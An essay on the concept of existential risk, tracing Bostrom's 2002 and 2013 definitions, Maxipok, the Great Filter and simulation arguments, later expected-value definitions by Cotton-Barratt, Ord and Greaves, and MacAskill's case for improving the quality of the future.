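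That explains why the same technologies looked so different to More and to Bostrom, which the chronology alone does not. It is less convincing as a sequence in which expansion came first and threat afterwards, because Drexler had described the end of the biosphere two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. The extropians also grew a little more cautious. Hughes records that in 2000 More replaced "Boundless Expansion" with "Perpetual Progress" and "Dynamic Optimism" with "Practical Optimism". Bostrom moved danger from the middle of his list to the top, but he never gave up the hope of a posthuman future, and that hope became his reason for taking danger so seriously.

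### How much of the concept needs transhumanism?

In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, because humanity cannot become posthuman if it dies out. Transhumanism therefore depends on avoiding existential catastrophe, as does almost any plan for the distant future, religious or secular. Critics sometimes treat existential risk as a transhumanist idea in disguise. They can cite Bostrom's claim, but they would need to show the reverse, that concern about existential risk depends on transhumanism.

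The wording of Bostrom's 2002 paper gives them a better argument. He divides existential catastrophes into four classes and defines three of them by whether humanity reaches a posthuman condition and how good that condition turns out to be. The remaining class, sudden extinction, is defined without reference to posthumans. Russell and Parfit had feared extinction without holding transhumanist beliefs, and so can anyone who thinks it would be very bad for humanity to die out early.

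Under Bostrom's 2002 classification, it would be an existential catastrophe if people kept roughly the bodies, minds and machines they have now, lived in peace for a billion years and died out only when the Earth became uninhabitable, because humanity would never have become posthuman. Only someone who shares the transhumanist view of what is worth becoming, or something close to it, would agree. The classification also describes permanent tyranny and permanent collapse as failures to reach posthumanity, but someone who only wants free and prosperous human lives has reason enough to call those catastrophes.

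People can expect the technologies behind the threats on Bostrom's list without welcoming them. In *Defining Transhumanism*, Hanson (1998) proposed to define the movement only by the prediction that, within a century or two, new technologies would probably change the world so much that our descendants would in many ways no longer be "human". He asked where the people were who believed this and thought it terrible. Joy expressed that view less than two years later. Anyone who worries about replicators or hostile superintelligence must accept some version of Hanson's prediction, but need not want it to come true.

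Joy and Bostrom could therefore agree on much of the danger and still disagree about the remedy. If every country permanently gave up the most powerful technologies, Joy might regard the world as saved, while Bostrom would see a catastrophe of the kind he calls "technological arrest". Bostrom writes that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil, and acknowledges that this follows from his definition of them. A reader who rejects that part of the definition is left with the more modest point that people without advanced technology could not deflect an asteroid.

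By 2013 Bostrom based his case on "many theories of value" and no longer on the transhumanist one in particular. That seems right for extinction but not for a permanently human future, because a theory on which such a future is not bad gives no reason to prevent it.

Bostrom's transhumanism also included commitments that his definition of existential risk leaves out. In *Transhumanist Values*, he imagines someone painlessly killing the whole population and immediately replacing it with six billion very similar people. He says we ought to resist this strongly, because human beings "are not disposable". Yet it would not count as an existential catastrophe under his definition, because intelligent life would continue with its potential intact. His views were much further from Moravec's than the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in his definition might suggest.

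The same essay notes that 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman, and gives this as a reason, other things being equal, to develop the technology as fast as possible. Bostrom puts security ahead of speed, but for a transhumanist, every year of caution means that more people die without that chance. Someone who does not expect or want such technology loses less by waiting and may find it easier to accept limits on dangerous research.

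## What did Bostrom's 2002 paper argue?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group in danger, intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. He divides scope into three levels and intensity into two, which gives six categories of risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
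|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | Death (in a later copy, a fatal car crash) |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

In Bostrom's grid, existential risks are those whose harm is both global and terminal. Terminal harm does not have to kill, and Bostrom gives the permanent enslavement of a people as a local example. The same event can belong in different boxes for different groups. For example, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be endurable for humanity but terminal for the cities hit. The grid leaves out probability, so a likely disaster and a very unlikely one can share a box. Bostrom thinks a risk deserves more attention when it is likely and when people can reduce that likelihood.

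### A fear that proved groundless

Bostrom judges probability by what people know at the time, so he counts the atomic test of 1945 as the first existential risk that humans created. Some people feared that the heat might make atomic nuclei in the air react, and that each reaction would release enough energy to start more. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists summarised calculations showing that a patch of air, however hot, would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it.

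Bostrom is right to use subjective probability, because people have to decide with the knowledge they have. But his example, the fear that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, is less clear than it looks, because the size of the risk depends on whose knowledge one uses. Physicists had done much of the calculation before the test, and some of those present joked about the danger minutes beforehand. Yet James Conant, a senior official who watched the explosion, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

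Anxiety alone does not create a risk in this sense. Greaves distinguishes what a person happens to believe from the probability that their evidence supports, and points out that a bad day can make someone much gloomier about humanity's prospects. Bostrom's phrase "best current subjective estimate" better describes the probability supported by evidence. If he meant that, the first atomic bomb test posed an existential risk only to the extent that the calculations of the time left room for error.

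### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills |
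| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals have run out |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A human mind running on a computer makes itself vastly more intelligent and stops anyone else from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value | Competition eliminates every being that spends resources on unproductive pleasures |

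In the whimper scenario, Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly, which speeds up evolution enormously. Some of these minds spend part of their resources on what he calls hobbies. If they grow by 9 per cent a year and rivals without hobbies grow by 10 per cent, then after a thousand years the rivals will have grown about nine thousand times as much. Without near-perfect protection of property, the hobbyists may disappear altogether, and the winners might not even be conscious. Bostrom thinks the only way to prevent this may be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

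Because the last three definitions all refer to posthumanity, even a peaceful world that stays human forever counts as a crunch. Bostrom includes the case in which nobody blocks posthumanity but the technology proves too difficult, which he calls "technological arrest".

That case fits badly with Bostrom's general definition, on which an existential catastrophe curtails humanity's potential. If people never become posthuman because they were never able to, they have not lost any potential, but had less of it than they hoped. Bostrom could reply that something may be physically possible and still too hard for the people who attempt it. "Potential" would then have to mean what physics allows, which is much more than humanity could actually do.

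The four classes also omit slow extinction before humanity becomes posthuman. If births declined until humanity died out over several thousand years, the end would be too slow to count as a bang, and it would not be a crunch because human life would not continue.

### Why trial and error fails

Societies usually deal with a new danger by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and changing the rules afterwards. Bostrom calls this unworkable for existential risks, because there is no second attempt after a failure. He adds that people's instincts and institutions developed around dangers that have occurred many times, such as wild animals, poisonous food, car accidents and epidemics. No one has ever seen an existential catastrophe, so he expects people to fear it too little. He argues that they need to anticipate new threats, prevent them, and accept the moral burdens and economic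 costs of doing so.

Bostrom is right that people cannot learn from the final disaster, but they can learn from smaller ones of the same kind. He concedes in a note that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of large ones. People can also learn from near misses. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and the year after the Cuban missile crisis the two governments set up a direct communications link. Bostrom's point is strongest for a technology whose first serious failure would leave no chance to learn from it, such as a replicator that could consume the biosphere.

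### Evidence that does not come from a list of threats

Bostrom describes a direct and an indirect way to estimate humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to assign a probability to each possible disaster, add these up and subtract the total from one. This is correct only if each figure is the chance that this disaster is the one that ends humanity. Three independent dangers of 20 per cent each would leave a 51 per cent chance of escaping all three, but subtraction gives 40 per cent. The figures also depend on guesses about technologies that nobody has built. Bostrom therefore looks for indirect evidence in general features of the world.

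One such feature is the absence of any sign of life beyond Earth, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must almost never succeed. Hanson named this step the Great Filter in 1998. If a billion Earth-like planets were close enough for us to notice such a civilisation and none had produced one, the chance of a given planet producing one would probably be no more than about one in a billion.

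The filter may be behind us, for instance in the first self-copying molecules or the change from simple to complex cells, or it may lie ahead, if almost every civilisation destroys itself soon after reaching a certain level of technology. Bostrom thinks the early steps could include enough very improbable ones to explain the silence, so we can currently infer little about our prospects from the paradox. That would change if scientists found life that had arisen independently on another planet, because the early steps would then look easier and more of the improbability would have to lie ahead. Bostrom would consider such a discovery bad news, and would find the remains of multicellular creatures especially depressing. A future filter need not be a catastrophe, however, because a civilisation that flourished at home and never spread would also be invisible to us.

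Bostrom also warns against taking comfort from how long humans and their ancestors have survived, since this record could be the result of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Suppose that natural disasters destroy life on 999 of every 1,000 Earth-like planets before intelligence evolves. Everyone able to study the past lives on a planet where life survived, so they find a record of survival, just as they would if such disasters were rare. The argument works only if the universe has enough planets for life to survive on some of them. It removes a reason for confidence but gives no reason to expect disaster. Bostrom discusses the doomsday argument under the same heading, but thinks that applying it to our actual case would be a mistake.

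Bostrom is not entirely consistent about what humanity's past survival shows about future risk. A few pages later, he suggests that natural causes are unlikely to kill humanity in the next century or two because they have not done so in hundreds of thousands of years. He then acknowledges the selection effect but leaves open how much it weakens this inference.

The simulation argument starts from the possibility that posthumans might have enough computing power to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and runs a million simulated histories, simulated histories would outnumber original ones by ten thousand to one. Someone who could not tell the difference should then expect to be in a simulation. Avoiding this conclusion requires believing either that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilisation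 runs many such simulations. The argument also assumes that a computer could produce minds like ours, which some philosophers deny.

Bostrom calls the result pessimistic because anyone who believes they are not in a simulation must rule out some hopeful futures. It is weak evidence for extinction, though, because even if nothing goes wrong, posthumans might forbid such simulations or have no interest in them. If we are in a simulation, whoever runs it might shut it down, which Bostrom lists among the possible bangs.

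Bostrom's last indirect argument is about a psychological effect he calls the good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the dangers that make good stories. Few people have seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning or a successor, because it would not be entertaining. But that ending may be more probable than an invasion that human heroes defeat.

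This warning is sensible, but Bostrom presents it as a supposition and admits that research on how people judge risk is mixed. In one survey, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field, which suggests overconfidence. Other studies found that the public overestimates many everyday health risks. Errors about personal risks also may not carry over to existential ones. The good-story bias could also make parts of Bostrom's own list seem too frightening, since hostile machines were familiar from films long before 2002.

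These arguments are mainly useful for correcting other estimates. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he described this as a subjective opinion.

### Maxipok and the worst case

Bostrom's practical rule, which he calls Maxipok, is to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible. An outcome is okay if it avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too, and because he thinks they tend to spend their efforts on projects that feel good rather than those that do the most good.

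Bostrom rejects maximin, the cautious rule of choosing the act with the best worst-case outcome, because the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does. Some physicists have speculated that empty space in our part of the universe is unstable, and that a bubble of more stable space could spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One might already be on its way from a distant galaxy. If it arrived next week, people who had begun a year of parties would have had a better week than people who had begun a year of costly precautions against nuclear war, so maximin favours the parties. Maxipok favours the precautions, because they raise the chance of an okay outcome and the bubble is equally likely either way.

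Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike, so following it can lower expected value when a precaution makes the future safer but worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of terrorists causing extinction with bioweapons from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also make the future 5 per cent worse at all later times, through more authoritarian control and less diversity. If a surviving world without this government has a value of 100, the expected value is 99 without it (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it (1 × 95). Someone who follows Maxipok would still choose the government.

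Such cases would hardly matter if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Bostrom later acknowledged that his concept is a better guide the more sharply the probable futures divide into very good and very bad ones. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, thought that they mostly divide this way. In the commenter's view, most lasting arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves.

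The world government example still succeeds, because no one would call a 5 per cent loss drastic. But it is an objection to a strict principle, and Bostrom claimed only that maxipok was a rule of thumb. It is a reasonable guide when the available choices differ a lot in safety and only a little in the kind of future they would lead to.

### What is "desirable"?

The definition of a shriek depends on what is desirable, and Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing this. He relies on cases that most people would condemn, such as a world that reflects the preferences of one selfish mind, rather than supplying a theory of value. This approach is enough for extreme cases, but it does not help classify a posthuman world in which everyone is blissfully happy and nobody discovers or creates anything, which some people would call a success and others a shriek.

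The other classes need value judgements too. A whimper is the loss of "the things we value", and a crunch is a catastrophe only if posthumanity is worth reaching. Even for bangs, Bostrom says his definition assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it would be better not to exist, a collective decision to die out would not count as an existential disaster. Few people will object to that assumption, so the missing theory weakens the concept least in cases of extinction. It weakens Maxipok more, because two people with different ideas of a desirable future could both follow the rule faithfully and work against each other.

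### Could a long delay be a catastrophe?

Bostrom then makes a concession that could overturn much of his advice. Many people alive today strongly want not to die. If a posthuman future is desirable largely because they would live to see it, then one that arrives after nearly all of them are dead is a shriek. Without a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread freezing of the dead for later revival, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would then be "a major existential risk". In a note, Bostrom adds that on this view the 150,000 deaths a day may be part of an existential disaster that is already happening. He does not decide whether people now alive should be given this special importance.

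He does not work out what this would mean for Maxipok either, but it could make the rule favour an alarming degree of risk. Suppose a careful path to posthumanity takes eighty years and carries no risk of extinction, while a reckless one takes ten years and has a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone. If people now alive count specially, the careful path almost certainly ends in a shriek, so its chance of an okay outcome is close to zero. The reckless path has a 40 per cent chance, so Maxipok would favour it.

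Giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live leads to the opposite answer. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a delay of eighty years uses up only about eight millionths of one per cent of that time. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that standard utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, even though every year of delay loses a vast number of possible lives.

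Bostrom (2026) returned to the interests of people now alive in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on AI far more capable than humans. It adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only people who already exist. In its simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left, and a successful launch of superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 through better medicine. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

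Waiting may be even better if it makes the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of a little over nine years. The launch would then still have about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If he had to draw a practical lesson, it would be to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

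Bostrom returned to the reason behind his 2002 concession, now citing 170,000 deaths a day, but not to the question of definition. He treats delay as harmful to existing people and does not call it an existential catastrophe. He writes that existential risk becomes a central concern from an "impersonal" perspective, which also includes possible future generations. Separating the two concerns this way is clearer than making both depend on the word "desirable", but it does not settle how much weight each should have. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had originally planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective as well, and that this work "might never get done".

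## How has the definition changed since 2002?

By 2013 Bostrom had stopped defining existential catastrophes by whether people become posthuman. In his paper for *Global Policy*, he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to bring intelligent life from Earth to a "premature" end, or to ruin for good most of its potential for "desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" were new. The first excludes an extinction that comes at the end of a long and successful history, which Bostrom calls an existential success, and the second makes a value judgement part of the definition.

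He also redrew his grid of risks. In the 2002 version, the widest category was harm to everyone in the world. The 2013 version adds harm to many generations and harm to all or almost all future generations. Only crushing harm in that last category counts as existential.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

The new classes refer to technological maturity, Bostrom's term for the point at which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels that will ever be feasible.

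| Class | What happens | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | – |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Collapse without recovery, a lasting plateau, or repeated collapse |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and cannot be put right | Mature technology never put to good use, or good use that is bound to decay |
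| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | – |

The newer definition fixes several faults in the 2002 list. A fall in births that ended humanity over several thousand years now counts as extinction. If becoming posthuman turns out to be impossible, the feasible maximum is lower, and people who reach it have not stagnated. People who could remake their bodies but choose to stay human have not stagnated either, because a mature civilisation need not use its powers.

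A peaceful world that keeps roughly today's technology for a billion years is still an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because it is a plateau. He argues that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives. Someone who thinks a billion good years on Earth would be enough has little more reason to accept this than the posthuman version.

Bostrom describes extinction and stagnation in factual terms, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. One of his examples of a flawed realisation is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. The factual classes fit a little awkwardly with the general definition, since stagnation counts even if nothing desirable was lost. Bostrom accepts something like this, saying that an existential catastrophe need not be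 bad all things considered, because it might, for instance, prevent a worse one.

### A tyranny that might end

The word "permanent" is hard to apply when recovery is possible but unlikely. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people should try to prevent it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But it would be odd to call it one if humanity later escaped and recovered. They instead count any event as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out "a large fraction of expected value".

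Suppose a regime takes over and has a 10 per cent chance of ever ending. Ignoring other dangers, the future is worth 100 if people are free and nothing if the regime lasts. The takeover therefore cuts expected value from 100 to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count it as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever follows. If the regime then collapses, expected value returns to 100. They call a large gain like this an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and the chance of one "existential hope". If the regime instead closed the last way out, expected value would fall from 10 to zero, which would be a second existential catastrophe.

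In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord again defined existential risk in terms of humanity's potential. A forum post, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes his definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is one that threatens such destruction. Ord saw no need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. His definition is much easier to remember than Bostrom's, but whether it covers tyranny depends on what "potential" means.

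Greaves tests three readings of "potential" in Ord's definition. If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, the tyranny leaves it at 100, because humanity could still escape. Even extinction might not reduce it on this reading, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. If potential is the value to expect when humanity acts as well as it can, the tyranny still reduces it only slightly, because humanity would then end the tyranny. Greaves therefore prefers to read potential as expected value, which makes Ord's definition equivalent to the one from 2015. She notes, though, that Ord also intends the loss to be permanent.

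| Definition | On the day the regime takes over | After it has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only, as in American law | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | Unclear, with a 90% chance that the loss is permanent | It was not one |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | A catastrophe | It was one, and the collapse was a eucatastrophe |
| Ord, 2020, if potential is the best possible future | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
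| Ord, 2020, if potential is expected value | A catastrophe | It was one, unless the loss has to be permanent |

The definitions differ less in practice than the table suggests. Before the takeover, such a regime would have counted as an existential risk under both Bostrom's definition and the 2015 one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the definitions usually agree, and they recommend the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it is sufficient.

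### How big a loss, and who does the estimating?

"A large fraction" needs a yardstick, and Greaves uses immediate, painless extinction. Write *V* for the value of the future, *C* for the event in question and *X* for immediate extinction. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E(*V*) − E(*V* given *C*) > α × [E(*V*) − E(*V* given *X*)]

where E stands for expected value and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves thinks 50 or 90 per cent would both be reasonable. For the tyranny, the left side is 100 − 10 = 90. With α at 50 per cent the right side is 50, and the takeover is clearly a catastrophe. With α at 90 per cent the right side is also 90, and it narrowly fails. Greaves doesn't mind this vagueness, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

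The phrase "given *C*" raises a harder problem. Suppose the rulers secretly know that nothing can ever remove them, while everyone else still reasonably hopes for a revolt. If the secret leaks, people will expect a much worse future, but the leak only reveals a catastrophe that has already happened. Greaves's solution is to ask what the leak would cause rather than what it would reveal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective chances, which don't depend on anyone's evidence. The objective chance of recovery vanished when the regime became secure, so the leak doesn't affect it.

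Expected value can also fall steeply when the most likely future has not changed. If humanity has a 98 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 2 per cent chance of settling the galaxy, worth 10,000, the expected value is 298. An event that rules out settlement cuts this to 100, a loss of about two-thirds. By the 50 per cent standard that is an existential catastrophe, even though settlement was very unlikely to begin with. Anyone who adopts the 2015 definition has to accept such results or add a condition.

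Existential hope has attracted less discussion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, and that people who try to prepare the world for whatever obstacles come are already working for existential hope. Greaves finds the connection obscure, since preparing for dangers sounds like reducing existential risk. When a good future is uncertain, making it more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The idea of existential hope is more useful where the bad outcome is already expected. Under the tyranny, people have 10 left to lose and 90 to gain, so "existential hope" describes their situation better than "existential risk".

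### Rival terms

Many researchers avoid these puzzles by writing about global catastrophic risk instead. Beard and Torres collect several definitions of that term besides the loose one from Bostrom and Cirkovic. One sets the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's people or comparable damage. Another requires significant harm to all of humanity or a large part of it. A group of biosecurity specialists wrote a definition for biological disasters alone, which must be too severe for governments and the private sector to control together.

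The influenza of 1918 passes the lower threshold that Bostrom and Cirkovic suggest but killed well under a tenth of humanity, so whether it counts depends on the threshold used. A tyranny that killed nobody could qualify only as "comparable damage", and someone would have to decide how much lost freedom equals 800 million deaths. People can use these definitions without agreeing on what humanity ought to become, but the definitions put a disaster followed by full recovery in the same category as human extinction.

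Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, goes back to the ordinary meaning of "existential". Beard and Torres quote his view that an existential risk is at base a threat to "some thing's existence", so one always has to say what is under threat. In practice, he says, researchers study threats to the species or to crucial parts of civilisation. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he uses the narrower phrase "human species-level threats". On the broad reading, a small island nation could face an existential risk from the sea. Politicians often use the term this way, but this reading drops what made Bostrom's concept distinctive, the loss of nearly everything that could come later.

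Other authors think the standard definitions draw attention away from the worst outcomes. Some researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, write about suffering risks, or "s-risks". Beard and Torres describe these as risks of a future with vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen. In the tyranny example, a lasting regime was worth zero, the same as extinction. If the regime tortured its subjects and was worth −50 instead, the expected value after the takeover would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35, and the takeover would be worse than extinction.

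Beard and Torres suggest that Bostrom would accept a technologically mature civilisation as an okay outcome even if it contained more suffering than happiness. That seems unfair to the 2013 classes, since such a future would realise little of the possible value and so count as flawed. But Bostrom did set the matter aside, saying in a note that his grid could be extended to "hellish severity", for states much worse than death, but that he would not explore this. His term covers both an empty universe and one full of suffering, and anyone choosing which danger to reduce needs to distinguish them.

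A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that vast numbers of people would live lives worse than death if they were able to end them. The commenter makes an exception for cases where someone deliberately creates suffering to blackmail people who care about it. A regime with enough control over its subjects could also prevent them from ending their lives.

### Why each generation wanted its own definition

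Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk into three "waves", which overlap and share many people. The first was transhumanist and utilitarian. Its members hoped for an enormous posthuman future, and a definition limited to extinction would have left out most of the ways that future could be lost.

The second wave grew out of effective altruism after 2009. Its members needed a common measure to compare work on existential risk with different causes, such as fighting malaria or ending factory farming. They used expected value, which did not require anyone to share the transhumanist hope. It also allowed for partial losses and recoveries, which matter when deciding where the next donation should go.

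The third wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, many of whom do not think the aim is to maximise future value. They often prefer to name the event, such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and let readers judge how bad it would be. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, separates "Going Extinct" from "Being Extinct" and says the harm lies in what happens to living people as humanity dies out, not in the absence of later generations. On her view, Parfit's war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than his war that kills 99 per cent of people, so there is little reason to draw a sharp line around existential risk.

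This account explains a good deal, but individual authors don't keep to it. Ord helped write the expected-value definition and five years later published one based on potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote one of the third wave's main papers on classification, cited Bostrom's 2013 definition in his 2025 review, then narrowed it for his own purposes to scenarios connected with extinction. Researchers seem to choose a definition to suit the task at least as often as to express a philosophy.

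### Does "potential" smuggle in contested values?

The word "potential", as Bostrom uses it, implies approval even though it sounds neutral. A teacher who says that a child has potential likewise means the potential for something good. A critic can therefore accept every fact in Bostrom's argument and still reject the conclusion that a permanent plateau would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar worry in *Democratising Risk* about how moral values enter the analysis of risk.

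Part of the objection concerns words that look factual but depend on value judgements. The IEET essay asks whether "intelligent life" would survive if humanity died out in a long volcanic winter and chimpanzees did not. Bostrom had already answered this in a 2013 note, where he took "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, so chimpanzees would not count. But choosing those abilities over others, such as the capacity to suffer, is a judgement about what matters.

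Bostrom's main reply is that people with very different moral views have reason to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the human future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society and the lives of people's grandchildren. Adams thought people owed that project some loyalty, regardless of total happiness. Bostrom adds that most people, after careful discussion, would probably want their governments to prevent such a catastrophe. Many also believe they should pass on what their ancestors left them, and religious believers may think it wrong to destroy God's creation. Beard and Torres, who often criticize him, agree that every mainstream ethical theory seems to imply that causing human extinction is wrong, though most give it less weight than utilitarianism does.

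This is a good reply for extinction, though a few philosophers disagree. James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites, thinks it hardly matters when humanity ends, provided it does not end too soon. The reply also works for a cruel and endless tyranny. It doesn't work for a comfortable plateau, because most of Adams's project could continue there for a billion years, even if the sciences eventually discovered everything they could with the tools available.

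Bostrom also responds to such cases by arguing that people may be badly wrong about what is valuable and should keep their options open. He wants future people to have more knowledge, better judgement, more technology and greater ability to cooperate, without having corrupted their values along the way. He illustrates the danger with a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that only looked best at the time. This is a strong argument against locking anything in early, but a weaker one for reaching technological maturity, because someone who thinks certain powers should never exist will see the option to use them as part of the danger.

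Ord's wording leaves more open to interpretation. It does not specify whether a humanity that stays on Earth forever has lost its potential, and he says that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or our successors. People with different values can therefore share the definition, but they may use it for years without noticing that they disagree about which events it covers.

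### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether avoiding catastrophe is too modest an aim. He separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, from Flourishing, the quality of the future if people avoid that. Using figures close to his own views, he supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one.

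The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the value of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the odds of survival, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Improving the future only from a tenth to an eighth as good as the best would add as much expected value as making survival certain.

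These calculations compare the size of the two problems but leave out how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill admits that flourishing is probably harder to influence and calls this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. The result also depends mostly on the figure of a tenth. If a surviving humanity could expect a future nine-tenths as good as the best, certain survival would add 18 points and perfect flourishing only 8.

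The comparison between survival and flourishing also depends on the definition of existential catastrophe. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) uses the term for a near-total loss of value this century, so a lasting future a tenth as good as the best would count as survival. Under Bostrom's 2013 classes, the same future could well be a flawed realisation, and so an existential catastrophe, if humanity had reached technological maturity and could not improve it. Under the 2015 definition, reaching that future would be a small gain, because people could previously expect only 8 per cent of the best future's value. Bostrom had already counted some of what MacAskill calls work on flourishing as reducing existential risk.

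MacAskill's narrower usage is better here. He thinks a society most people would call a utopia, free of today's worst faults, might still fall far short of the best feasible future. It would be a stretch to call such a society a catastrophe and put it in the same category as extinction. But if the term covers only near-total losses, avoiding existential catastrophe settles much less about how good the future will be.

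*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi in 2026, gives a way to count both effects without stretching the term. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for acting. The benefit of acting is

(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) × *K*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub> × (*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>)

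If the future is worth 100, a world government that ends a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 per cent worse scores 0.01 × 100 = 1 for safety and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 for the quality of the future, a net loss of 4. Scoring the two separately lets people debate each on its merits, and less depends on what counts as "existential".

Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, to make permanent. MacAskill proposes that they aim for "viatopia" rather than a final destination. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. Governments would still have to agree on who takes part in those decisions.

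## Which threats were listed, and how did the lists change?

Leslie's 1996 book has the longest list of threats in this literature. A review by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reprints more than twenty of its entries, from nuclear war to "Unwillingness to rear children". Bostrom's paper followed in 2002. A year later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book for general readers, titled *Our final hour* in the United States (Rees, 2003). The American judge Richard Posner considered many dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004) but kept only four for close study, as the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*.

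Bostrom and Cirkovic gave most threats a chapter each in 2008. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave a probability for each one, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review covered only what could kill everyone.

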